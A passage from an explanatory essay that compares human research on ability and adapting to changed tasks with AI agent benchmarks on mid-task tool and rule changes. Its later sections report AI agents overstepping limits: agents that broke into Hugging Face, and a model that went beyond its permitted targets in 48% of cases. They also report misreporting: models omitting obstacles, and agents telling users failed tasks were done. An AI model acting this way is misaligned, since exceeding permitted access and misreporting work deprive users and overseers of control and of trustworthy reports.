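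But experiments with task scores mostly use students, while supervisors can rate only people who have jobs, so a difference between the two kinds of measure could partly be a difference between the two kinds of people. Stasielowicz also compared general ability tests, tests of specific abilities, and a third group that combined college admission tests with school or university grades. Grades reward diligence as well as ability, and supervisors' ratings may too. Comparing subgroups in a meta-analysis can suggest what matters, but researchers would have to test the same people in several ways to find out.

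### Adapting compared with doing the job

Optimists about ability tests think the tests are most useful when work is changing, because routine work leaves little to figure out. If they are right, ability should predict adaptive performance better than it predicts ordinary job performance.

Myre and colleagues found only two studies that linked general cognitive ability to adaptive performance, although Stasielowicz had already found 47 samples for his meta-analysis. One of the two studies is *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, whose participants were undergraduates. Myre and colleagues cite neither Lang and Bliese's article nor Howe's. Differing definitions and Stasielowicz's inclusion of unpublished work explain part of the gap between the two counts, but it also suggests that the people who run these experiments and the people who study workplaces don't read each other's work much.

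The main workplace evidence comes from *Predicting Adaptive Performance* (2002), in which Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues gave cognitive tests, personality measures and three new questionnaires to 739 military personnel. Supervisors rated how well each person adapted, using the eight kinds of adaptive performance that Pulakos had helped identify two years earlier.

According to Myre and colleagues, the researchers tested the link between ability and each of the eight kinds in three situations, for a total of 24 tests. They found a positive link in 11 of them, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.16 and a mean of 0.12. With 739 people, any correlation above about 0.07 is statistically significant, and chance alone should produce only about one significant result in 24. So the link is very probably real, but it is weak. If the other 13 correlations were below 0.07, the mean of all 24 was below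 0.1.

Personnel psychologists long quoted a correlation of 0.51 between general cognitive ability and ordinary job performance. Sackett and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a mean correlation of 0.16. The two numbers aren't comparable because the 0.16 is uncorrected, while analysts reached 0.51 by applying two corrections to an observed correlation of about 0.28.

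The first correction is for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and this noise weakens every correlation with their ratings. Analysts estimate the correlation without this noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, for example, a correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.36 and one of 0.16 becomes 0.21.

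The second correction is for restricted range. Employers tend to turn away applicants who do badly on tests or at school, so the people they hire differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. This correction is much more open to dispute, because analysts have to know how far selection narrowed the range. Sackett and colleagues applied it only to predictive studies, in which researchers test people first and measure their performance later. Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues' study was concurrent, meaning they tested people already in the job.

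On the observed scale, the figures are these. The last column assumes that scores follow the usual bell curve.

| Ability and ... | Observed correlation | How often the abler of two people does better |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, older figure | 0.28 | 59 in 100 |
| Job performance, studies from this century | 0.16 | 55 in 100 |
| Supervisors' ratings of adaptation, mean of the 11 positive links | 0.12 | 54 in 100 |
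| Score after the change in the tank game | 0.32 | 60 in 100 |

These figures are a poor basis for judging whether ability matters more for ordinary work or for adapting. The corrected 0.51 for ordinary work is about four times the 0.12 for adapting, but the 0.12 is uncorrected. The tank game's 0.32 for adapting is twice the observed 0.16 for ordinary work, but a game score is a very different measure from a supervisor's opinion.

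The fairest available comparison is between 0.12 and 0.16, but it still needs an adjustment because Sackett and colleagues' figure is for overall performance, while each of Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues' correlations is for one kind of adaptation. A total of several ratings is usually easier to predict than any one of them, for the same reason that a total of several ability tests is a better measure than one test. For example, if ability correlates at 0.09 with each of eight ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with one another, ability will correlate at 0.12 with their total.

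The correlation of 0.12 in one military sample is a little below the average for job performance, but it is well within the normal range. After allowing for chance, Sackett and colleagues estimated that the correlation with job performance varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.09, so it should lie between roughly 0.04 and 0.28 in about four settings out of five. The military result therefore gives no support to the idea that ability matters more for adapting than for doing the job, and little support to the idea that it matters less.

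Comparisons within a single study are better because the people, tests and scoring stay the same. The experiments make such comparisons, but their results conflict. More able people's lead grew after the change in LePine's tasks and shrank in the tank game. A workplace study could make the same kind of comparison by having supervisors rate the same employees separately on routine work and on adapting. But a supervisor who thinks well of someone is likely to rate them highly on both, which would make intelligence's correlations with the two ratings look more alike than they should.

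### Experience, personality and goals

Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues tested new questionnaires about people's past experience of situations that call for adapting, their interest in such situations and their confidence in handling them. Some of the questions about past experience helped predict supervisors' ratings even after the researchers accounted for ability and personality.

When the existing predictors are this weak, adding a modest one can improve prediction a good deal. A question that correlates at 0.15 with the ratings and not at all with ability would raise the combined correlation from 0.12 to 0.19. This measures what experience adds to ability and personality. It can't establish which of the three matters most, because it doesn't measure what ability would add for an employer who already knew about experience and personality.

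The finding fits the case of the veteran nurse in Austin, who had used paper charts before the computers arrived. But a reputation for adaptability could explain both the experience and the good rating. The people studied had already served for some time, and supervisors may give the most varied assignments to those they think can cope with them. Experience also predicted adaptive performance in only one of two samples in another study that Myre and colleagues reviewed, from 2003.

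Results for personality are mixed. Myre and colleagues list how often each trait was related to adaptive performance in the expected direction:

| Trait | As expected | No significant link | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and distress), expected to hurt | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Extraversion | 3 | 2 | 0 |
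| Agreeableness | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A count like this gives every study equal weight, but one of the four studies with no significant link for openness is a meta-analysis (Huang and colleagues, 2014), which should count for far more than any single study. Its result makes the benefit of openness in the aircraft experiments look less general.

The one negative result for conscientiousness also comes from the aircraft experiment with individuals, in which dependable people made worse decisions after the rules changed. An experimenter can measure how long someone keeps following a rule that no longer works, but a supervisor may see only a careful, punctual, hard-working person and rate that person highly on everything. It is also possible that conscientiousness does help in most jobs, because employers usually announce changes and expect people to study the new procedure. Dependability would be a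 handicap mainly when nobody has said that the old procedure is out of date.

Myre and colleagues class most links between personality and adaptability as weak by the usual rules of thumb. The strong links in their review are with three leadership styles, how well leaders manage other people's emotions, and working in an organisation that encourages learning. These links alone don't show that leadership matters more than intelligence.

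When employees describe their workplace and also rate their own adaptability, contented ones may rate both generously, which would inflate the correlation between the two. That correlation can't be compared directly with the one between a timed test and a supervisor's rating.

The same caution applies to goal orientation. Stasielowicz's 2019 meta-analysis pooled 76 correlations from 35 studies for learning orientation and 86 from 28 for performance orientation. These correlations are stronger when adaptation is measured by ratings than by task scores, so goal orientation could seem to matter more than ability in one set of studies and less in another, even if the people in them didn't differ.

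### From an hour in the laboratory to years in a job

Students and online volunteers differ from a workforce in ways that affect the correlation. Universities select students by ability, so student samples cover a narrower range of it. Researchers can narrow the range further when they exclude participants. Stasielowicz excluded 49 of the 311 people who finished his stock-pricing task because they had got worse during the practice phase. That is reasonable in a study of how people lose a skill, since they need to have one first. But some of those people may have found the task too hard, and excluding them would make the sample more alike in ability.

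The stakes are also low. Paid participants in that study received €5 for about half an hour. Stasielowicz points out that people may put little effort into a task when their job doesn't depend on it. An able person who doesn't try to work out the new rule will look like someone who can't adapt.

Jobs last longer than experiments, which could change the result in either direction. A nurse has years to form habits, while a participant in an experiment has perhaps an hour or two. If old habits interfere with new ones, experiments probably understate how much skilled workers lose when a procedure changes. But a job also lasts long enough that recovery can matter more than the first bad week. Suppose one worker's weekly output drops 20 points when a new system arrives and recovers by 5 points a week, while another's drops 15 and recovers by 2. After three weeks the first worker has lost more output,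 45 points against 39. By the time both are back to normal, the first has lost 50 points and the second 64, so measuring only the first three weeks would wrongly favor the second worker.

Laboratory tasks also make nearly everyone a beginner, whereas adapting in a job may depend largely on experience. Pelgrim and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers. Some hold that the ability to adapt is specific to a field and grows with experience in it, so a surgeon who improvises well in the operating theatre may not do so elsewhere. Others think it extends to tasks outside a person's own field. GMA should matter more if the second group is right. Nobody has established how much ability a person needs for a given degree of novelty. It is also unknown whether a change that is new to everyone, such as the sudden closure of US airspace after the attacks of 11 September 2001, calls for different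 qualities from one that is new only to the person facing it.

Supervisors' ratings can also miss some kinds of adaptation. One of the reviews that Pelgrim and colleagues cover, on safety management, counts breaking a rule or improvising around a fault as adaptation, but a supervisor may regard the same behaviour as misconduct or never hear about it. Most experimenters score accuracy, which doesn't measure speed, although in an emergency a correct answer that comes too late can be as bad as a wrong one.

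Employers could supply much better evidence than either ratings or games. Many already test applicants and record output, and they often replace software. A company that moved its offices to a new system one at a time could compare each employee's output before and after the move, using the offices still on the old system as a comparison group. With ability scores from hiring and several months of output records on either side of the move, researchers could fit the discontinuous growth model to a real change and find out whether employees with higher scores lose more output, recover faster, or both.

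## Whether high-scoring AI models cope when tools or rules change mid-task

A company that picks an AI model from a ranking, like an employer who hires by test score, assumes that the score predicts how well the work will be done. Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools (programs that look up a train time or change a file, for example) and reading what the tools return. Tools fail, developers revise them, and users change their minds. Many studies run a model on the original version of a task and then, from scratch, on a changed version. Fewer change something while the model is working. This limits the evidence on mid-task changes, although researchers should be able to collect much better data on AI models than on employees, because they can put one model through the same task hundreds of times.

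### One score for many benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) usually do well on others, much as people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for a set of five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40–60% for people. These figures suggest that a general capability score, which summarises a model's results over many benchmarks in one number, loses fairly little information.

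The 90% comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the benchmark scores that captures the most variation, called the first component. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this method treats all variation as shared, including the effects of one benchmark's phrasing or answer format. Even if five benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture 20% of their variation. The method overstates the shared variation only slightly when correlations are high. If every pair of the five benchmarks correlates equally, a first component of 90% implies correlations of 0.875, so about 87.5% of the variation is shared.

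The choice of models matters more. A large new model beats a small old one at nearly everything, so a sample with both will show a strong general factor. Among models of similar strength, the factor should explain less of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and one of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

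### Tools that fail during the work

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closest to a task-change experiment. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most runs one tool call went wrong. In some of these runs, the model got an error message because the tool had timed out, the tool had disappeared or an input had been renamed. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

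The models treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with an error message, 59% of runs with a wrong value, and 27% of runs where the tool call had worked. The rate was almost the same for all three kinds of error message, although they call for different responses, so the models seem to have reacted to the presence of an error message. In *AgentCheck* (2026), the five agents similarly passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data.

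Three of Kraishan's six models were reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before they act. He paired each with an ordinary version from the same family. Extra reasoning tends to raise scores on problems with checkable answers, but the reasoning versions recovered only about as often as the ordinary ones. They noticed faults less often (by 9 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10 points). Three pairs are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but they do show that a model can act more flexibly without noticing more faults.

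A run counted as a recovery if it ended in the same state as the same model's run without a fault. This standard is noisy, because even two runs without a fault matched only 63% of the time. Only losing a tool clearly lowered the rate below that baseline, to 40%. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the model noticed it. Some of that difference came from which models noticed faults more often, and the rest could be due to chance.

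The most consistent model appears to have lost the most when a fault occurred. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, 84% of pairs of fault-free runs matched, but the model recovered in 68% of runs with a fault. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, only 42% of fault-free pairs matched, and the models recovered in 39% to 44% of runs with a fault. These three had little consistency to lose, and consistency is not the same as ability, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether stronger models cope better.

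### Tools that come back different

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 tasks with successive versions of the same tools. The tools came from 123 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside programs. Such tools change often. In the published histories of a larger set of servers, developers had modified or withdrawn 55% of the original tools by the latest version.

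To produce the new versions, a Claude model rewrote the tools' code one change at a time, for example by adding a price filter to a tool that looks up train tickets. Another model then scored each agent's work from 1 to 10. Here are the average scores for completing the task:

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 0.99 | 14% |
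| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 1.04 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 0.38 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.40 | 5.72 | 0.68 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | 0.96 | 15% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | 0.72 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | 0.77 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | −0.11 | −2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | −0.09 | −2% |
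| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | −0.03 | −1% |

We calculate that the 12 models' scores before and after the changes have a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the models stayed in exactly the same order. Someone who chose a model by its original score would therefore still have got one of the best. But stronger models also tended to lose more points (the rank correlation between original score and points lost is 0.74), as more able people did in the tank game.

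Much of the 0.74 correlation comes from the four weakest models, which lost little or nothing. Two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B, did badly with both sets of tools. Among the eight models with the highest original scores, the correlation is only 0.29. The top three started within 0.08 points of one another, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.38 points and the other two lost about 1. Liu and colleagues also tested these three with real older versions of 50 servers. Opus scored 4% lower than with the current versions, and the other two scored about 12% lower. So models with similar scores on the original task can differ a lot in how well they cope, as these three did in both tests.

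However, each run started afresh, with the new tools' descriptions in view. The model had no practice with the old tools, so it had no old method to give up. The test was like starting every player in the tank game on the new map.

The researchers also wrote the tasks for the original tools and kept only tasks solvable with those tools, so some of the loss may come from a worse fit between task and tools. The test with real versions is consistent with this, because the models did worse with older tools than with current ones.

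Adding tools lowered scores more than removing them. For the three strongest models, adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average and rewriting a description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by 0.13. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found something similar with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. They renamed inputs, kept outdated examples in the descriptions and added tools that resembled the right one, and the added tools caused most of the drop in performance.

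On one benchmark, the changes made the small model fail 45 of 200 tasks that it had got right before. An automatic check could detect all 45 faulty calls. When the researchers showed the model what was wrong with a call, it corrected 33 of them, so in most of these cases it could use the new interface once it knew its exact mistake. In a separate set of runs, retrying without that information raised accuracy only from 59% to 61%.

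Memory can help or hurt a model when its tools change. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory module, its score on the changed tools rose from 6.24 to 6.71. But *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) reports that memory methods designed for unchanging tools often led agents to use fewer tools and complete fewer tasks after a change, because what they remembered was out of date. This is closer to the problem of old habits in people, since the agent applies what it remembers from the old version to the new one. A model that starts afresh each time avoids this problem but also learns nothing from the old version.

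Programmers face a related kind of change when a library, a collection of code that their own program relies on, gets a new version. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) gave four models official documentation of such changes and asked them to repair code, choosing from a menu of possible fragments. The models also saw examples of inputs on which the repaired code had to work. Each model made 456 attempts:

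| Model | Correct repairs | Wrong repairs that passed the checks | Same, with one extra check aimed at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 398 | 22 | 7 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 354 | 49 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 320 | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 268 | 98 | 24 |

The models that made more correct repairs also let fewer wrong ones through, mostly because they made fewer mistakes. Of the attempts that did not end in a correct repair, 38% passed the checks for GPT-5.6-luna and 48% to 52% for the other models, a much smaller gap than the one between 22 and 98.

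The stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, was better at checking its own work, though. Each model also wrote tests based on the documentation. When these tests were later run on the model's own wrong first attempts, GPT-5.6-luna's caught 43 out of 45, while the other models' tests missed about a third. But the documentation already described what had changed, and the study has no scores for the same work before the library changed, so it can't show which models' performance fell more.

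### Hidden rules that reverse

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used on people since the 1940s, is in effect a small task-change experiment. A person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (April 2025) reported that every model tested was much less accurate than people. The models did no better after many turns under a new rule than after a few, even though the instructions said that the rule would change.

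That result is out of date. In March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues reported card-sorting results for ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The sorting rule changed after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses needed to reach that point. Eleven people who could see their earlier moves, as the models could, averaged 0.84, or about six guesses per rule. On text versions of the test, the best models matched or beat the human range. The models did better on card sorting than on the two other tests, which involved reasoning and searching boxes for hidden tokens.

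The models did worse when the cards were pictures. The weaker models made most of their mistakes on those cards after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. So they often had trouble sticking to the new rule, and a test that recorded only whether a model found it would miss this.

The scores can't show whether stronger models' performance dropped less when the rule changed, because they average over every rule, including the first. Five correct answers are also too few to build a strong habit. And because the test is so well known, the models' training data probably includes many descriptions of it, from which they may have learned that the rule changes, even if the prompt doesn't say so.

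### Events that arrive during the work

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a simulated smartphone, with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps, in which things happen while the agent is working. They scored several abilities separately:

- Execution tasks need a series of actions but contain no surprises. One is to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under.
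- In adaptability tasks, the agent's own actions have consequences that force it to revise its plan. For example, it arranges for the user and a friend to view a property, and the friend writes back to suggest another time.
- Noise tasks add random tool failures, changed tool formats and irrelevant messages.
- Time tasks require the agent to act at a given moment, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes.

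These are the percentages of tasks that some of the models completed on a single attempt. All of these models are from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
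| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The full results cover 14 configurations of ten models. By our calculation, the rank correlation between execution and adaptability scores is 0.96, and between execution and noise scores 0.90. The correlation between execution and adaptability is still 0.86 among the seven configurations that were best at execution, so it doesn't only reflect the gap between very weak and very strong models.

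Part of that link comes from how the benchmark works. A run ends as soon as the agent gets one part of a task wrong, and in adaptability tasks the first part comes before the surprise, so an agent that is poor at ordinary execution will often fail before it has to adapt. The user also warns the agent in the request that the friend may suggest a change, and explains what to do about it. The 0.96 is good evidence that stronger agents complete more of these tasks, but much weaker evidence that they are better at adapting.

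The gap between a model's execution and adaptability scores doesn't measure how much worse it does when a task changes, because the two sets contain different tasks. But Froger and colleagues did test Claude 4 Sonnet on one set of tasks with varying amounts of noise. It completed 31% with no noise, 35% with a little, 24% with the usual amount and 8% with a lot. We can't tell whether noise affects stronger models less without similar figures for other models.

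The Time tasks are an exception to the general pattern. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's execution score from 31.9% to 69.2% but lowered its Time score from 5.2% to zero, because the clock kept running while it reasoned. When the researchers stopped counting the models' response time, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34% of the Time tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 8% to 27%.

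### Unfamiliar environments

Models can also be tested on tasks that are new from the start. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize also found that the two models sometimes dropped a correct idea or kept following a wrong one.

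OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon surpassed those scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up where it also keeps its internal reasoning from one step to the next. At maximum effort in the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

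ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a model learns a new game, but not whether it would notice a rule change partway through, because the games' mechanics are fixed. A model that learns new games quickly should also be able to relearn a changed task quickly, once it has noticed the change.

The difference between the two set-ups also makes it harder to predict performance from a model's general score. At low effort the gap was even wider, with the model scoring 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other. A model's results on the same games can depend heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps, and a general score for the model alone can't reflect that.

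### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

Sometimes a change makes a task impossible, and the right response is to stop and tell the user. In some episodes, *Bench2Robust* (2026) blocks every useful route from start to finish and treats handing the problem back as the correct response. In other episodes, tools fail at random but never more than twice in a row, so a longer run of failures gives an agent some basis for concluding that a route is blocked.

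After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI designed a test of what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in real use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI had learned from the incident by the time of the newer model, so the improvement may not come from greater general ability.

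In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an agent may have noticed the problem and even found a sensible way round it, but the user doesn't find out that anything went wrong. A benchmark that scores only the finished work could miss the omission too.

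OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. But in Kraishan's study, telling two models to check every tool result did not help them notice more faults. It may be easier to prompt a model to report an obstacle it has found than to notice a hidden one.

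## What the human findings allow one to infer about AI systems

More intelligent people usually perform better after a task changes, so an employer who expects changes has some reason to prefer applicants with high test scores. Applying the same reasoning to AI models requires assuming that a model's score predicts what that particular model will do, that the model adapts in roughly the way people do, and that whoever chooses the model cares more about how well it performs after the change than about how much its performance drops.

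### What a score forecasts for one model

The tank-game study tested 184 separate people, and the next job applicant will probably resemble people psychologists have already tested. Existing AI models are a worse sample for predicting how the next one will behave, because there are few of them, many share training data or components, and developers usually intend the next one to be different.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human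 forecasters.

Similar models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In the test with rewritten tools, stronger models tended to lose more points, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 12 models. If all 12 count as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.29 to 0.92. But they came from only five developers. If they provide only as much evidence as five independent models, the interval is about −0.41 to 0.98, which leaves open the possibility that stronger models tend to lose fewer points.

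The general factor across models also partly reflects how new they are. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. On an older leaderboard, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Human populations have no equivalent of a developer making its next model ten times bigger. A correlation across models that differ in age and size may therefore do little to help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

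Some developers also train models to do well on the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing training data to match a set of common benchmarks produced a model that ranked first on those benchmarks but only third on other tasks.

Even a sound correlation across models may not hold within a single model. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) gives the example that countries that drink more coffee per person produce more per hour worked, but heavy coffee drinkers within a country may be no more productive than anyone else. Similarly, if high-scoring models cope well with unexpected changes, it doesn't follow that raising one model's score would make it cope better.

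Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that an agent does by typing commands on a computer and changed something that a successful solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on unchanged tasks and from 7% to 11% on changed ones, so it was still only about a fifth as successful after a change. Another version, trained on the same number of tasks but with changed conditions in half of them, had almost the same success rate on unchanged tasks (56%) and about two and a half times the success rate on changed ones (28%).

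### Which steps of adapting have a counterpart

A nurse who goes back to paper charts gets faster with each shift, even if she keeps no notes on what she learns. A deployed model usually doesn't improve through repetition alone, because its weights (the numbers set by training) are fixed. Whatever such a model learns after deployment has to be in its context (the text it is currently working from), its notes or some other stored memory. If it keeps following an old routine after the task changes, the routine may come from its training or from the record of its recent work, and the user can delete only the record.

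Models go through something like noticing and diagnosing a change. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge how far each agent got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 79% of runs and revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. A judge from another company would have been better, since GPT-5.5 may follow its own reasoning more easily. When the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, they regained 72% of the lost performance on average, so much of the difficulty was in finding out what had changed.

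Experience with a task can stop an AI agent from checking whether the task has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then changed one detail of the tool without warning, such as renaming the field for participants or making priority 1 the lowest instead of the highest. The tool accepted outdated requests without an error message. When only the documentation listed the current fields, agents new to the task consulted it in every run, while experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs. One experienced agent noticed that the tool's description no longer listed a field but used it anyway, because the tool had accepted it before.

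The experiment includes the comparison that the tank game lacked, a group of beginners who start on the new version. When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, success rates were:

| Agent's experience | Success |
|---|---|
| With the current version of the tool | 100% |
| None | 63% |
| With the old version of the tool | 23% |

Agents with outdated experience did 40 points worse than beginners, so the old routine interfered with their performance. This interference accounts for slightly more than half of the 77-point gap between agents with current experience and those with outdated experience. However, the user had stated the old meaning in the earlier request, so the agents may have been following what looked like a standing instruction more than a habit.

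In a related set of tasks with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience did worse with more practice, succeeding 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Abler people may lose more when a task changes because they learn more from the same hour of practice. The length of a model's record of earlier tasks, however, depends largely on how people use the model, so a strong model with a short record may have less to unlearn than a weak one with a long record.

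Niessen and Lang couldn't tell whether old rules came to people's minds at the wrong moment or just took up space in memory. Researchers can separate these explanations in models. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same item and asked for its current value. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right item. Equally long texts without updates caused almost no errors, so the old values were interfering and length was not the main problem. When small models gave an old value, a simple classifier could usually still find the current value in their internal activity. Redirecting the models' attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors.

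Larger models handle simple updates much better. But in logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they saw only the final state. These logs also require a model to follow a long chain of moves, so old values may not be the main reason for the errors.

Deleting the history also deletes useful knowledge, and *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off in agents that see less of their earlier conversation. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a lasting memory led Qwen 3.6 27B to make fewer calls to commands that no longer worked (2.05 per task, down from 3.67), but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make more (2.76, up from 2.38).

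An agent with fixed weights relearns largely by correcting its notes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on series of 16 to 32 related tasks, with one to three unannounced changes in each series. When a change made a correctly recorded fact out of date, the agent's notes contained the new fact in 21% of cases after the first affected task and in 65% after the fourth. The notes kept about 90% of what was still true.

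As with people, how well AI systems coped just after a change was partly separate from how well they recovered later. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest average score over all tasks but the ninth-highest on the first task after a change. It ranked second for how soon its notes were fully correct again.

### A better model that is riskier to rely on

Suppose model A completes 90% of tasks before a change and 70% after it, while model B goes from 70% to 62%. These figures are invented. For every 1,000 tasks, they mean:

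| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before the change | 100 | 300 |
| Failures after the change | 300 | 380 |
| Extra failures | 200 | 80 |

A is the better choice for someone selecting a model, because it fails less often both before and after the change. But B would be safer if a manager hires only enough staff to repair the number of failures expected from the model's score before the change, which is 100 for A and 300 for B. After the change, 200 of A's failures would go unrepaired, compared with 80 of B's.

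The manager's mistake is in the staffing. Enough staff for 300 repairs could deal with all of A's failures but would miss 80 of B's. A is the better model, but it needs a larger reserve of supervision on top of what its normal performance suggests. It is right to select a model by its level of performance after the change and to set the reserve by how much its performance dropped.

A's larger loss is also easier to detect, just as a run of errors is a clearer sign that something has changed to someone who rarely makes them. If staff check 20 tasks finished after the change, they should expect about six failures from A. At A's old failure rate, six or more would occur only about 1% of the time. They should expect seven or eight failures from B, but eight or more would occur 23% of the time even if nothing had changed.

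This works only if staff inspect the work itself. In 347 of the 348 cases where Xu and colleagues' experienced agents failed despite complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done.

### A test built on the human design

Researchers could measure both the level and the loss by adapting the task-change experiment. An agent would first practise one kind of work, keeping its notes and history, until its score levelled off. They would then copy the agent with everything it had stored. Some copies would continue with the same task, while the others would get an unannounced change. On any later task, the loss is the average score of the copies that had no change minus the average score of those that did. In a human study, researchers have to estimate the score a person would have had without the change, using the growth model to extend that person's earlier learning line.

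Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a small version of this test. Agents did scheduling work with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. After 40 turns, which included one change in the reliable group, Ye continued each run in three ways: the same group stayed reliable, an earlier group became reliable again, or a group that had never been reliable became reliable. These are the percentages of turns in which the agent completed the work, beside each model's general capability score.

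| Model | General score | No change | Back to earlier tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
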